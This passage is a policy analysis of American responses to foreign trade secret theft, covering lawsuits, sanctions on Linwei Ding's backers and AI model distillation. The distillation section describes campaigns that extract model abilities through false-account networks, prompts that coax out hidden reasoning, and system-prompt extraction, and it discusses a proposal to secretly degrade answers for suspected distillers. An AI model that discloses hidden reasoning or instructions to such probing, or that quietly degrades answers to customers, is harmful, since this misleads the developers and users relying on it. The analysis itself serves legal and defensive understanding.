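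Lyons also wants allied countries to enforce one another's trade secret judgments. A plaintiff that won in Chicago could then collect from the defendant's bank accounts, stock and unpaid invoices in Germany or Japan without proving the theft again. The 2019 Hague convention on civil judgments excludes intellectual property, so the allies would need a new agreement.

The agreement would have helped Motorola, since Hytera sold radios in many countries. But two-thirds of Motorola's award was punitive, and German and Japanese courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. Unless the agreement changed that, Motorola could have collected at most $135.8 million of its $407.4 million award in those two countries. The agreement would have done little for AMSC, because Sinovel's business was overwhelmingly in China.

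Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments in ordinary commercial disputes since 2017, but a plaintiff could not rely on them to do so in a trade secret case against a favoured company. A reciprocal agreement that included China would also require American courts to enforce Chinese judgments, which Micron might not want given the Fuzhou court's order against it.

### Suing in China

Cohen told the same Senate hearing that talk of "IP theft" had led American officials to press China for prosecutions and enforcement campaigns and to give less attention to private lawsuits. He argued that China has been fairly willing to carry out these prosecutions and campaigns, partly because they increase the power of the state. China's administrative enforcement system, which American negotiators have also pushed to expand, awards victims no compensation. Chinese courts hear about 500,000 civil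 intellectual property cases a year, compared with 9,000 to 19,000 criminal ones. Foreign companies bring only a small share of the civil cases.

Cohen thinks more foreign companies should sue in Chinese courts, which often decide within six months, at low cost, and readily grant injunctions. Published studies suggest that foreign owners often do well there. In 2013, a Shanghai court granted the American drug company Eli Lilly an early injunction in a trade secret case.

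The studies are weak evidence, because companies that expect unfair treatment don't sue, and the courts choose which decisions to publish. In 2024, the courts published only 31 of the Supreme People's Court's 4,213 intellectual property cases. Cohen concedes that the data are incomplete, that the judges are not independent and that there are reasons to suspect discrimination. Eli Lilly's case also differs from AMSC's. Eli Lilly was suing a former employee, while AMSC was suing one of China's largest turbine makers and waited three years for its first substantive hearing.

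Chinese law has improved for owners of trade secrets since AMSC sued. Under a 2019 amendment, an accused company has to disprove misappropriation once the owner produces preliminary evidence of it. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court awarded the Chinese carmaker Geely about 640 million yuan (nearly $90 million) against a Chinese competitor that had hired away its staff. An American AI developer suing a state-backed laboratory would be closer to AMSC's position, and it would have to describe its training methods to a Chinese court. Suing in China makes more sense for a company that does business there and whose secret the defendant already knows in full.

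Cohen also recommends letting companies enforce non-compete agreements when a skilled employee leaves for a job abroad. These agreements bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set period, and a company can enforce one without proving theft. Chinese courts enforce them, and Cohen says plaintiffs win these cases more often than trade secret cases. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, bans them and can release people who signed one in another state before moving there.

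This could have helped Micron, which says YMTC hired at least 20 NAND engineers. It would not have stopped Karabasevic or Linwei Ding, who copied files while still employed. It would also restrict engineers who had taken nothing, including Chinese citizens who wanted to go home to work.

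## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a foreign competitor copy some of a model's abilities without stealing files or relying on a departing engineer. During 2026, American developers and federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, often through false accounts. The developers have good evidence that someone collected the answers. It is less clear how much Chinese models gained from them, and trade secret law probably covers only part of what the companies took.

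### How distillation works

The developer of a weaker "student" model puts questions to a stronger "teacher" model, records the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar ones. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps too. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to produce answers that earn high grades.

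Developers regularly distill their own models, because a small student can handle many requests more cheaply than a large teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The company objects when competitors distill its model Claude, which its terms of service forbid.

### What the developers reported

In February 2026, Google said a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models. Anthropic's report, published on 23 February, was the most detailed and covered three Chinese developers and about 24,000 false accounts.

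| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Account data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Account data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Account and network data, and timing that fitted its product plans |

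Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with other customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

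In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily match that rate, so an AI developer has to compare accounts to find such a campaign.

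On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a different method. It said that since early July, operators had been manipulating the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, which customers do not normally see. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or entered its databases.

### The government's allegations

Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo on 23 April about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly based in China. The memo did not name any companies. Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

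In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a new Anthropic model, to build its own Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since late 2024. They listed American models each company had allegedly used, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

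Some details of the agencies' accusations cannot be right. The agencies said DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. The accusation against DeepSeek may still be true, since it could have used older models such as GPT-4o, but these mistakes are a reason to treat the rest of the lists with caution.

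### What the evidence supports

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on the volume and pattern of the questions, which it could observe directly. Its identification of the companies is plausible, and it says other firms saw the same actors in some cases. But Anthropic described its account data without releasing it, so outsiders cannot check the link between the accounts and the companies. Anthropic also could not see what the companies did with the answers. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI tied the core of the campaign it found to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

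The evidence of state involvement is weaker. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the agencies hedged even the claim of awareness. Official awareness would not be enough for an economic espionage charge, because the charge depends on what the company itself intended or knew.

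None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and described the September one as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed that progress to self-reliance and said the United States should stop making unfounded accusations, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). The statements CNN quotes do not address the false accounts.

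### How much ability the answers transfer

A model can learn a lot from a fairly small number of another model's answers. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it trained a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model. Qwen-32B then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained Qwen-32B by trial and error instead, the model solved only 47%.

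Researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained a model called s1 on just 1,000 examples of reasoning written out by Gemini. Its score in the same competition rose from 27% to 57%, though part of the gain came from making the model reason for longer. By that standard, even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek could matter. However, both experiments started with models that were already capable, and mathematics suits this method because the examples are easy to check.

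OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers and shows them summaries. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes an experiment published in November 2026 in which OpenAI tested the value of hiding the reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model, the first on a teacher model's full reasoning and the second on the summaries and final answers. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, so hiding the reasoning protects something useful. The comparison does not measure how much the second copy gained from what customers can see.

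Evidence about the accused companies' own models is indirect. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic released Fable only six weeks before Kratsios made his accusation, and K3 is large, with 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot had probably done most of K3's training before it could query Fable. Fable's answers may have improved K3 late in training, but Moonshot can hardly have built K3 mainly from them.

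The agencies based their "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, neither of which shows how much companies gained from them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's V3 often identifying itself as ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of a campaign because the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

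Distillation misses much of what stolen weights or a training recipe would provide. The student model learns only what the teacher's answers reveal, and its developer still needs a strong model to start from and chips to train and run it. A student that only imitates its teacher will struggle to overtake it, but one that the teacher grades may keep improving. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, because its developer has little reason to collect refusals. Anthropic considers missing safeguards a serious national security risk.

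### Whether a model's answers are trade secrets

CNN described the agencies' allegation as theft of trade secrets, but the agencies wrote more cautiously of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" and of violated terms of use. An ordinary answer is not a secret from the customer who paid for it, and developers generally let customers publish the answers they receive. A developer would therefore have to argue that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which no customer could learn from a few thousand questions.

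The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife had a database of life insurance prices from which anyone could get free quotes online. A programmer working for a competitor used automated requests to copy millions of quotes. The court held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that copying so much of it by machine could count as improper means of acquiring it. In 2024 the court upheld a judgment for Compulife.

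Compulife's case was easier because its quotes came from an existing database, and copying enough of them reproduced that database. A model does not contain a table of answers, and a second model trained to imitate it ends up with different weights. Observing a product's behavior to build a competing one is also close to lawful reverse engineering.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because the developer withholds it and competitors would benefit from it. The same is true of a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before the customer's first question. There is much less case law on extracting these. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, over an alleged attempt to extract its system prompt using someone else's medical credentials. The main difficulty with such a claim is again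 showing that the owner reasonably protected something that simple prompts can extract.

False accounts help the developer's case because the statute lists misrepresentation as improper means, and a company that invents customers to get around a ban misrepresents its identity. But the company must also have obtained a trade secret through the misrepresentation, and lying to get a public answer doesn't make that answer a trade secret.

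Breaking the terms of service is a weaker basis for showing improper means. The statute refers to breaching a duty of secrecy, whereas a ban on training competing models restricts how customers use answers they are free to show anyone. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering software in breach of its licence was not improper means under the state's trade secret law.

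### Contract, computer fraud and copyright

| Claim | What helps the developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | False accounts are a form of misrepresentation | Ordinary answers are not secret |
| Contract | The terms forbid training competing models | The account may belong to a reseller, and a breach is not a crime |
| Computer fraud | Evading a ban can be unauthorised access | Misusing permitted access is not |
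| Copyright | Logs can prove which answers the company received | Text that a machine wrote on its own has no American copyright |

A contract claim is the easiest to prove but may bring little money. hiQ, a data company, copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because anyone could view the pages. But the trial judge later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, an amount Alibaba could easily afford.

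Copyright law may also override a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X over the scraping of its users' public posts. X did not own the copyright in the posts, and the judge thought X was trying to create a private copyright system. AI developers could face the same objection if they sue over the copying of answers that nobody owns the copyright to.

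The anti-hacking law is more promising when a developer has shut a company out. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access a computer do not violate the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This probably protects a customer with a valid account who trains a competing model. A company that returns after a ban is in a weaker position, because in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. The law also carries criminal penalties, so prosecutors may find it more useful against distillation than the Economic Espionage Act.

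The developers are badly placed to ask for stronger copyright protection. Johnson notes that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that American AI companies built their own models on other people's work without consent or payment.

### Sharing information about campaigns

A network of accounts that Anthropic bans can move to OpenAI or Google, so each developer would benefit from the others' warnings. But developers hesitate to share these warnings because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. IPWatchdog reported that Helen Toner, the interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Senate in April 2026 that clearer antitrust guidance was the best immediate tool against distillation.

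The legal risk of sharing narrow security information, such as signs of false accounts, looks small. Just Security expects courts to accept such sharing, but expects company lawyers to stay cautious without official guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing cybersecurity information, and Congress added legal protection the next year. A similar statement on distillation would be quick and inexpensive to issue. It would need to exclude prices and product plans. A joint decision to refuse a customer would be harder to defend than an exchange of warnings.

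Toner also favoured measures that help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, according to CSET (2026). She wanted any protection of intellectual property to leave room for transparency about advanced AI. She called control over chips the best lever in AI competition with China, Legis1 reported. Chip controls would also limit distillation, because a developer needs chips to train the student model.

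The agencies recommended sharing information too, but they also advised developers to subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it. They would be less able to complain than customers whose accounts are closed. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has banned tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks. If a developer wrongly suspected 1% of 20,000 accounts, 200 customers would get worse answers.

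### The bills in Congress and ordinary research

Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April according to The Next Web, would give the government new powers to respond. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The government would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible, the networks that supply false accounts and any material help from foreign governments. It would publish a list of the attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets.

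Industry groups fear that cloud companies would have to run expensive checks on customers. Sanctions could also disrupt American firms that have built products on open Chinese models. Congress could add the bill to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October. In November OpenAI was still calling on Congress to legislate.

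The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members proposed in October, is milder. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that is normal among open-model developers, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Voluntary standards would be a modest response if one sponsor, Pat Harrigan, is right that copying lets Chinese companies stay only 6 to 12 months behind American ones while spending 5–10% as much.

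A broad definition could cover ordinary research. Academics use distillation to study models and to build small ones cheaply, and s1 depended on Gemini's written reasoning. OpenAI has already told Congress that it had seen suspicious behaviour from "some university research lab[s]", as Mahmood quotes it, and Google's complaint also covered researchers. A university group could send 100,000 requests, as many as in the campaign Google reported.

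Kratsios distinguishes legitimate distillation from copying that is "large-scale" and "covert". Scale is a poor test, because 1,000 examples were enough for s1, while an ordinary business may send millions of requests. Covertness is a better test. A rule against using false identities or evading bans to collect training data would cover most of what Anthropic reported without affecting a researcher who uses an account in her own name. The rule would miss a company that distils a model openly through a valid account, but the developer could close that account and sue for breach of contract.

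## Sanctions on those who profit: the action against Ding's backers

On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Linwei Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on MiraclePlus, the Beijing investor that gave it seed money. A judge had acquitted Ding of economic espionage two months earlier, but the sanctions law does not require a link to a foreign state. Sanctions restrict dealings with a person or company, and the government can impose them without a trial. They can reach foreign companies that prosecutors cannot, but those companies have far less chance to defend themselves than Ding had.

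### The findings against the five companies

The State Department imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The targets include MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. MiraclePlus grew out of the Chinese arm of Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the department's reason for each designation.

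| Company | Connection to Ding | Ground for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | He founded it in 2023 | It knowingly took part in significant theft of trade secrets, or benefited from it |
| MiraclePlus | It bought a stake in Zhisuan | It gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Phase I and Phase II funds | MiraclePlus manages them | MiraclePlus owns or controls them |
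| Zhiyuan Enterprise | The Phase I fund owns it | MiraclePlus owns or controls it |

The Act covers only theft on or after the day it became law. Ding had uploaded more than half of the alleged secrets by then, so the department can count those only if it also relies on his download of the files in December 2023. Zhisuan did not exist until October 2023, so the case against it is presumably that it benefited from what its founder had already taken. The clearest benefit was the investment, since Ding had told MiraclePlus about his experience with Google's internal systems. Lyons called the theft "a credential" in his Senate testimony.

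The case against MiraclePlus looks weaker. Ding applied to its programme on 30 May 2023, after the uploads for which the jury convicted him, and an investor cannot help with a completed theft. The Act also covers support given in order to benefit significantly from a theft, which fits the facts better. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that the finding does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

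MiraclePlus may not have known about the theft. Prosecutors say it asked to speak to the Google vice-president whose reference Ding had faked, and an investor who knew the technology was stolen would probably not have done that. The State Department, however, may not have needed to prove knowledge. The Act applies the word "knowingly" to those who steal or benefit, but the clause on supporters, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) quotes in part, does not repeat the word.

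### What Americans may no longer do

The Act offers a menu of penalties for companies and requires the president to impose at least five. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists the five that apply to each of MiraclePlus's affiliates:

- Treasury has frozen their property within American jurisdiction and prohibited all transactions with them, except imports of goods.
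- American banks may not lend any of them more than $10 million in a year, with a narrow exception.
- Foreign exchange transactions that involve them may not pass through the United States.
- The same applies to bank transfers.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The first penalty makes the others largely redundant, because a bank that may not deal with a fund at all cannot lend it $9 million either. Treasury froze property in this case, although it usually uses the list that names the companies without doing so. Voice of America (2026) therefore wrongly described the list as "non-blocking", meaning that it does not freeze property.

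Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, according to EconoTimes. Zhisuan got no grace period, but it probably has little to lose, since the judge in Ding's case found that he seemed unable to get the company running.

The two funds are also called Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, which suggests that they raise and invest Chinese currency. If so, losing access to American banks would barely affect their ordinary business. Other start-ups that MiraclePlus has backed may suffer more. Treasury automatically extends a freeze only to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties, so a stake like the 7% MiraclePlus took in Zhisuan would not trigger it. But American investors would have to avoid any deal involving MiraclePlus's shares in a start-up, and many will probably avoid the start-up altogether.

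China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The article includes no response from the companies.

### A law that went unused for three years

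The sanctions process starts with a report to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of sanctions with respect to theft of trade secrets* required the president to submit the first report within 180 days of the Act becoming law, and requires another at least once a year. Each report names foreigners who committed, supported or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, companies that any of them own or control, and the chief executives and board members of the companies involved. Dorsey & Whitney's *Congress, President Align on Powerful New U.S. Intellectual Property Protection Law* (2023) describes the reports as unclassified and public.

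According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to American security, foreign policy, the economy or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to lead to one. Once the president names someone, sanctions are mandatory unless he waives them in the national interest. But he decides whom to name, so he still has much control over whether the law is used.

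The government imposed its first sanctions under the Act on 24 February 2026, after three deadlines for reports had passed. The target was Operation Zero, a Russian broker, although Cleary Gottlieb's *PAIP Act Authorizes Sanctions for Trade Secret Theft by Chinese Actors* (2023) had expected mainly Chinese targets. Operation Zero openly advertises to the Russian government and dealt in "zero-day exploits", techniques for attacking software through flaws that have no fix yet. Peter Williams, an Australian employee of an American defence contractor, stole eight such exploits. The thefts ran from 2022 to 2025, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

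In February, the State Department used the Act to sanction Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk and Operation Zero the same day under older powers against cyberattacks, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act therefore added little. The action against Ding's backers in October is a better test of the Act because Treasury's notice cited no other authority.

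The two actions cover eight people and companies in nearly four years. LexBlog notes that the Act expires seven years after it became law, so it will lapse in January 2030 unless Congress renews it.

Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* suggests that victims "may now go on the offensive" against foreign companies. A victim could give the government evidence and ask it to impose sanctions, without the expense of a lawsuit. The victim would receive no compensation, though, and a company could use the process to damage a rival that would never get to question the evidence in court.

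### Why the sanctions succeeded after the espionage charges failed

The espionage charges failed for lack of proof that Ding had a foreign government in mind when he took the files, but sanctions under the Act don't require that proof. They can be imposed on a private Chinese start-up that profits from a theft just as they can on a ministry, and it doesn't matter whether Ding took the files before or after he met state officials. The judge left the theft convictions in place, and these established most of what the State Department needed. ABC News reports that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, but the sanctions do not depend on the result.

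The significant-threat requirement should have been harder to meet. The State Department said the stolen technology was critical to American innovation and competitiveness, but the threat depends on what others could do with it. Judge Chhabria had found that Ding never used the documents to build a product. The department could answer that the files might still reach someone more capable, but prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone.

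A court would examine that gap closely in a criminal trial, but under the Act the executive branch decides for itself whether the threat is significant. Morgan Lewis' *New Act Authorizes Sanctions for Trade Secret Theft* (2023) notes that Congress left "significant threat" undefined and that the companies have limited opportunities to challenge the decision in court.

### Xiaomi's successful challenge

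A sanctioned company can ask Treasury to remove it from the list, or sue. The judge decides whether the government followed the law and had a reasonable basis in its own records, rather than deciding afresh whether the company did wrong. The government can show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won a similar case, though not over trade secrets. In January 2021, the Pentagon designated it a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. District Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the designation in March, finding that neither the investments nor the award showed that the Chinese military controlled Xiaomi. AI and 5G were becoming ordinary features of consumer electronics,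 and the award had gone to hundreds of entrepreneurs. In May, the Pentagon agreed to remove the designation.

Lyons told the Senate that Xiaomi won in court because the Pentagon lacked enough unclassified evidence, and that the United States "cannot even maintain its own designations". He cites the current law on Chinese military companies, but the Pentagon had designated Xiaomi under an older one. The judge objected that the Pentagon's stated reasons did not meet the legal definition. In 2025, a judge in the same court upheld the designations of the laser-sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI under the current law. Xiaomi's case is therefore better evidence that courts can correct a badly reasoned designation than that designations do not last.

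MiraclePlus could similarly argue that its investment did not support the theft because it came afterward, and that Ding had deceived the firm about his reference. Zhisuan would have a harder time, because a jury convicted its founder of the theft. Even if Ding wins his appeal, the sanctions will stay in place until the government or a court lifts them.

### Cutting off supplies with the Entity List

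The government has two other ways to penalise a foreign company that profits from stolen secrets. The Commerce Department can add it to the Entity List, as it did with Huawei, and the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, can ban its products from the United States.

| | 2023 Act | Entity List | Trade commission ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president, through the State Department and Treasury | A committee of federal agencies | The commission, after a hearing |
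| Is proof of theft necessary? | Yes, in the government's own judgment | No | Yes, on evidence the company can contest |
| What it restricts | Most dealings with Americans, but not imports of goods | Supplies of American goods, software and technology | Imports of the products concerned |
| Review by a court | Limited | Very little | Appeal to the Federal Circuit |

The Entity List is the easiest to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced the addition of 80 entities in March 2025, ten times as many as the 2023 Act has been used against. The Commerce Department needs only to conclude that a company's activities are contrary to American national security or foreign policy. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Congress has also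 exempted these decisions from the general law under which Xiaomi sued.

The effect of an Entity listing depends on what the company still has to buy from American suppliers. Fujian Jinhua was listed before it began mass production and lost access to equipment it needed, while Huawei lost suppliers but kept growing. A Chinese AI developer would mainly fear losing access to advanced chips, which export controls already restrict for Chinese buyers. A listed developer could still sell its models to Americans. The 2023 Act includes Entity listing among its options, but it would have been a poor choice for MiraclePlus's funds, which invest money and have little need for American technology.

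### Import bans and downloaded models

An import ban does not require a court to have power over the foreign company, the issue that caused so much delay in the Pangang case. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, an American company can complain to the International Trade Commission about unfair acts in the import of goods, including the use of stolen trade secrets. It usually has to show actual or threatened injury to an American industry. If it wins, customs officers stop the goods at the border. If the foreign company does not appear, the commission can accept the complaint as true and ban its goods. The process often takes about a year and a half, and the victim receives no damages.

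An import ban can apply even when the theft takes place entirely abroad. Amsted, an American manufacturer, had licensed a secret process for making steel railway wheels to foundries in China. TianRui, a Chinese competitor, hired employees from one of those foundries, and they brought the process with them. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), the Federal Circuit upheld the International Trade Commission's ban on TianRui's wheels. It reasoned that the commission was regulating imports and their effect on an American industry, not punishing conduct in China. A chip that a Chinese company made from a stolen American design could be banned on the same basis, even if an engineer handed over the design in Shanghai.

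The commission has no such power over digital files. ClearCorrect, an American maker of clear dental braces, had its affiliate in Pakistan design the positions of patients' teeth and send the files to Texas, where ClearCorrect used them to print models for making the braces. A competitor, Align, complained that this infringed its patents, and the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. The Federal Circuit overturned the order in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), because the law covers "articles", which the court took to mean material things.

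Suppose a Chinese developer steals an American model's weights and offers a modified version to American customers. If they download it or send questions to a server in China, the commission can't act because nothing physical crosses the border. The commission could probably ban a robot or phone shipped with the model inside, but the developer could avoid the ban by shipping the device without the model and having the buyer download it later.

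Sanctions under the 2023 Act have the opposite weakness. They exempt imports of goods but not of technical data. If Treasury froze the developer's property, Americans could still import its phones but could no longer pay for its model. The sanctions might not stop free downloads, because American sanctions powers generally exempt "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer might persuade a court that published weights belong in that category. Copies would also remain on other websites.

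### Should penalties be automatic?

Lyons wants the penalties to be automatic once the Justice Department "establishes" that a company benefited from state-sponsored theft. The government would have to put the company on the Entity List, ban its imports and exclude it from federal contracts. The company would also face restrictions on its use of banks and the patent system. It could escape the penalties by giving up the stolen technology, paying restitution and accepting monitoring.

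Officials made eight designations in nearly four years, which supports the complaint that they rarely use discretionary penalties. But the proposal does not explain how the Justice Department would establish that a company had benefited from the theft or that a state was involved. If it had to do so in court, Zhisuan and MiraclePlus would have escaped the penalties, because prosecutors failed to prove a link to the state. The criminal cases against Sinovel, UMC and Huawei would not have triggered them either, since none produced a finding that a state had sponsored the theft. Pangang might have faced penalties after Walter Liew's conviction for espionage, but only on the basis of a trial in which it was not a defendant.

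If the department's own conclusion were enough to trigger the penalties, they would reach more companies, including innocent ones. Prosecutors were confident enough to try Fujian Jinhua, but a judge acquitted it. Under that version of the proposal, Jinhua could have suffered all five penalties before its trial began.

Congress could drop the requirement of state sponsorship and apply the penalties to any company convicted of trade secret theft. That would cover Sinovel, UMC and Huawei, and each would have had a chance to contest the evidence. But UMC pleaded guilty and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua in return for a fine it could afford. If pleading guilty had meant losing the American market, UMC would have had a strong reason to fight the charges. Prosecutors would need the power to waive some penalties for companies that cooperate, so the penalties could not be fully automatic.

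The exit terms are better than the rest of the proposal because they give a company a reason to compensate its victim. Sinovel paid AMSC when doing so ended its probation and secured a licence for the software. Giving up stolen technology is harder to verify than payment. A monitor could check that a developer had deleted stolen weights from the computers it let the monitor inspect, but the developer's engineers would still know any stolen training method.

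Lyons also wants the Commerce Department to ban imports of any product made even partly with stolen American intellectual property, as the United States does with goods made by forced labour. Such a ban would go well beyond the trade commission's powers. In *Kyocera v. ITC* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that an ordinary ban on one company's components does not extend to other companies' products that contain them. Under the proposal, a thousand-dollar laptop could be barred because a two-dollar memory chip in it used a stolen design, even if the laptop's manufacturer knew nothing about the theft.

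Forced labour is also easier to trace than stolen trade secrets. Customs officers can often find out which region or factory a shirt came from, and for goods from Xinjiang, American law presumes forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Officers can seldom tell from a chip whether its designers learned a technique from a stolen file, their own experiments or a published paper. If the Commerce Department made importers prove that a product contained no stolen ideas, few could do so.

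The ban would have had few Sinovel turbines to block, and it would do even less about a stolen AI model unless Congress wrote it to cover downloads as well as goods. The Commerce Department already has separate powers over foreign technology that threatens national security, and in 2024 it used them to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It can use these powers without proving theft, so they would be a quicker way to keep a Chinese model out of American businesses, though they would not stop people from using it elsewhere.

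## Paying companies and insiders to report theft

Prosecutors and sanctions officials can act only on thefts they know about, and many victims don't report them. Lyons asked the Senate for automatic penalties and for payments to companies and individuals who report theft. The payments to companies would usually be too small to persuade them to report, because they would come from penalties that foreign companies often do not pay. Rewards for insiders are more promising, provided they do not depend on collecting a fine.

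### Why victims stay silent

Reporting a theft is expensive. A company's lawyers and engineers may spend years helping prosecutors, and the company recovers money only if a court orders restitution and the thief can pay. Lyons thinks small and medium-sized companies can't afford detection and litigation.

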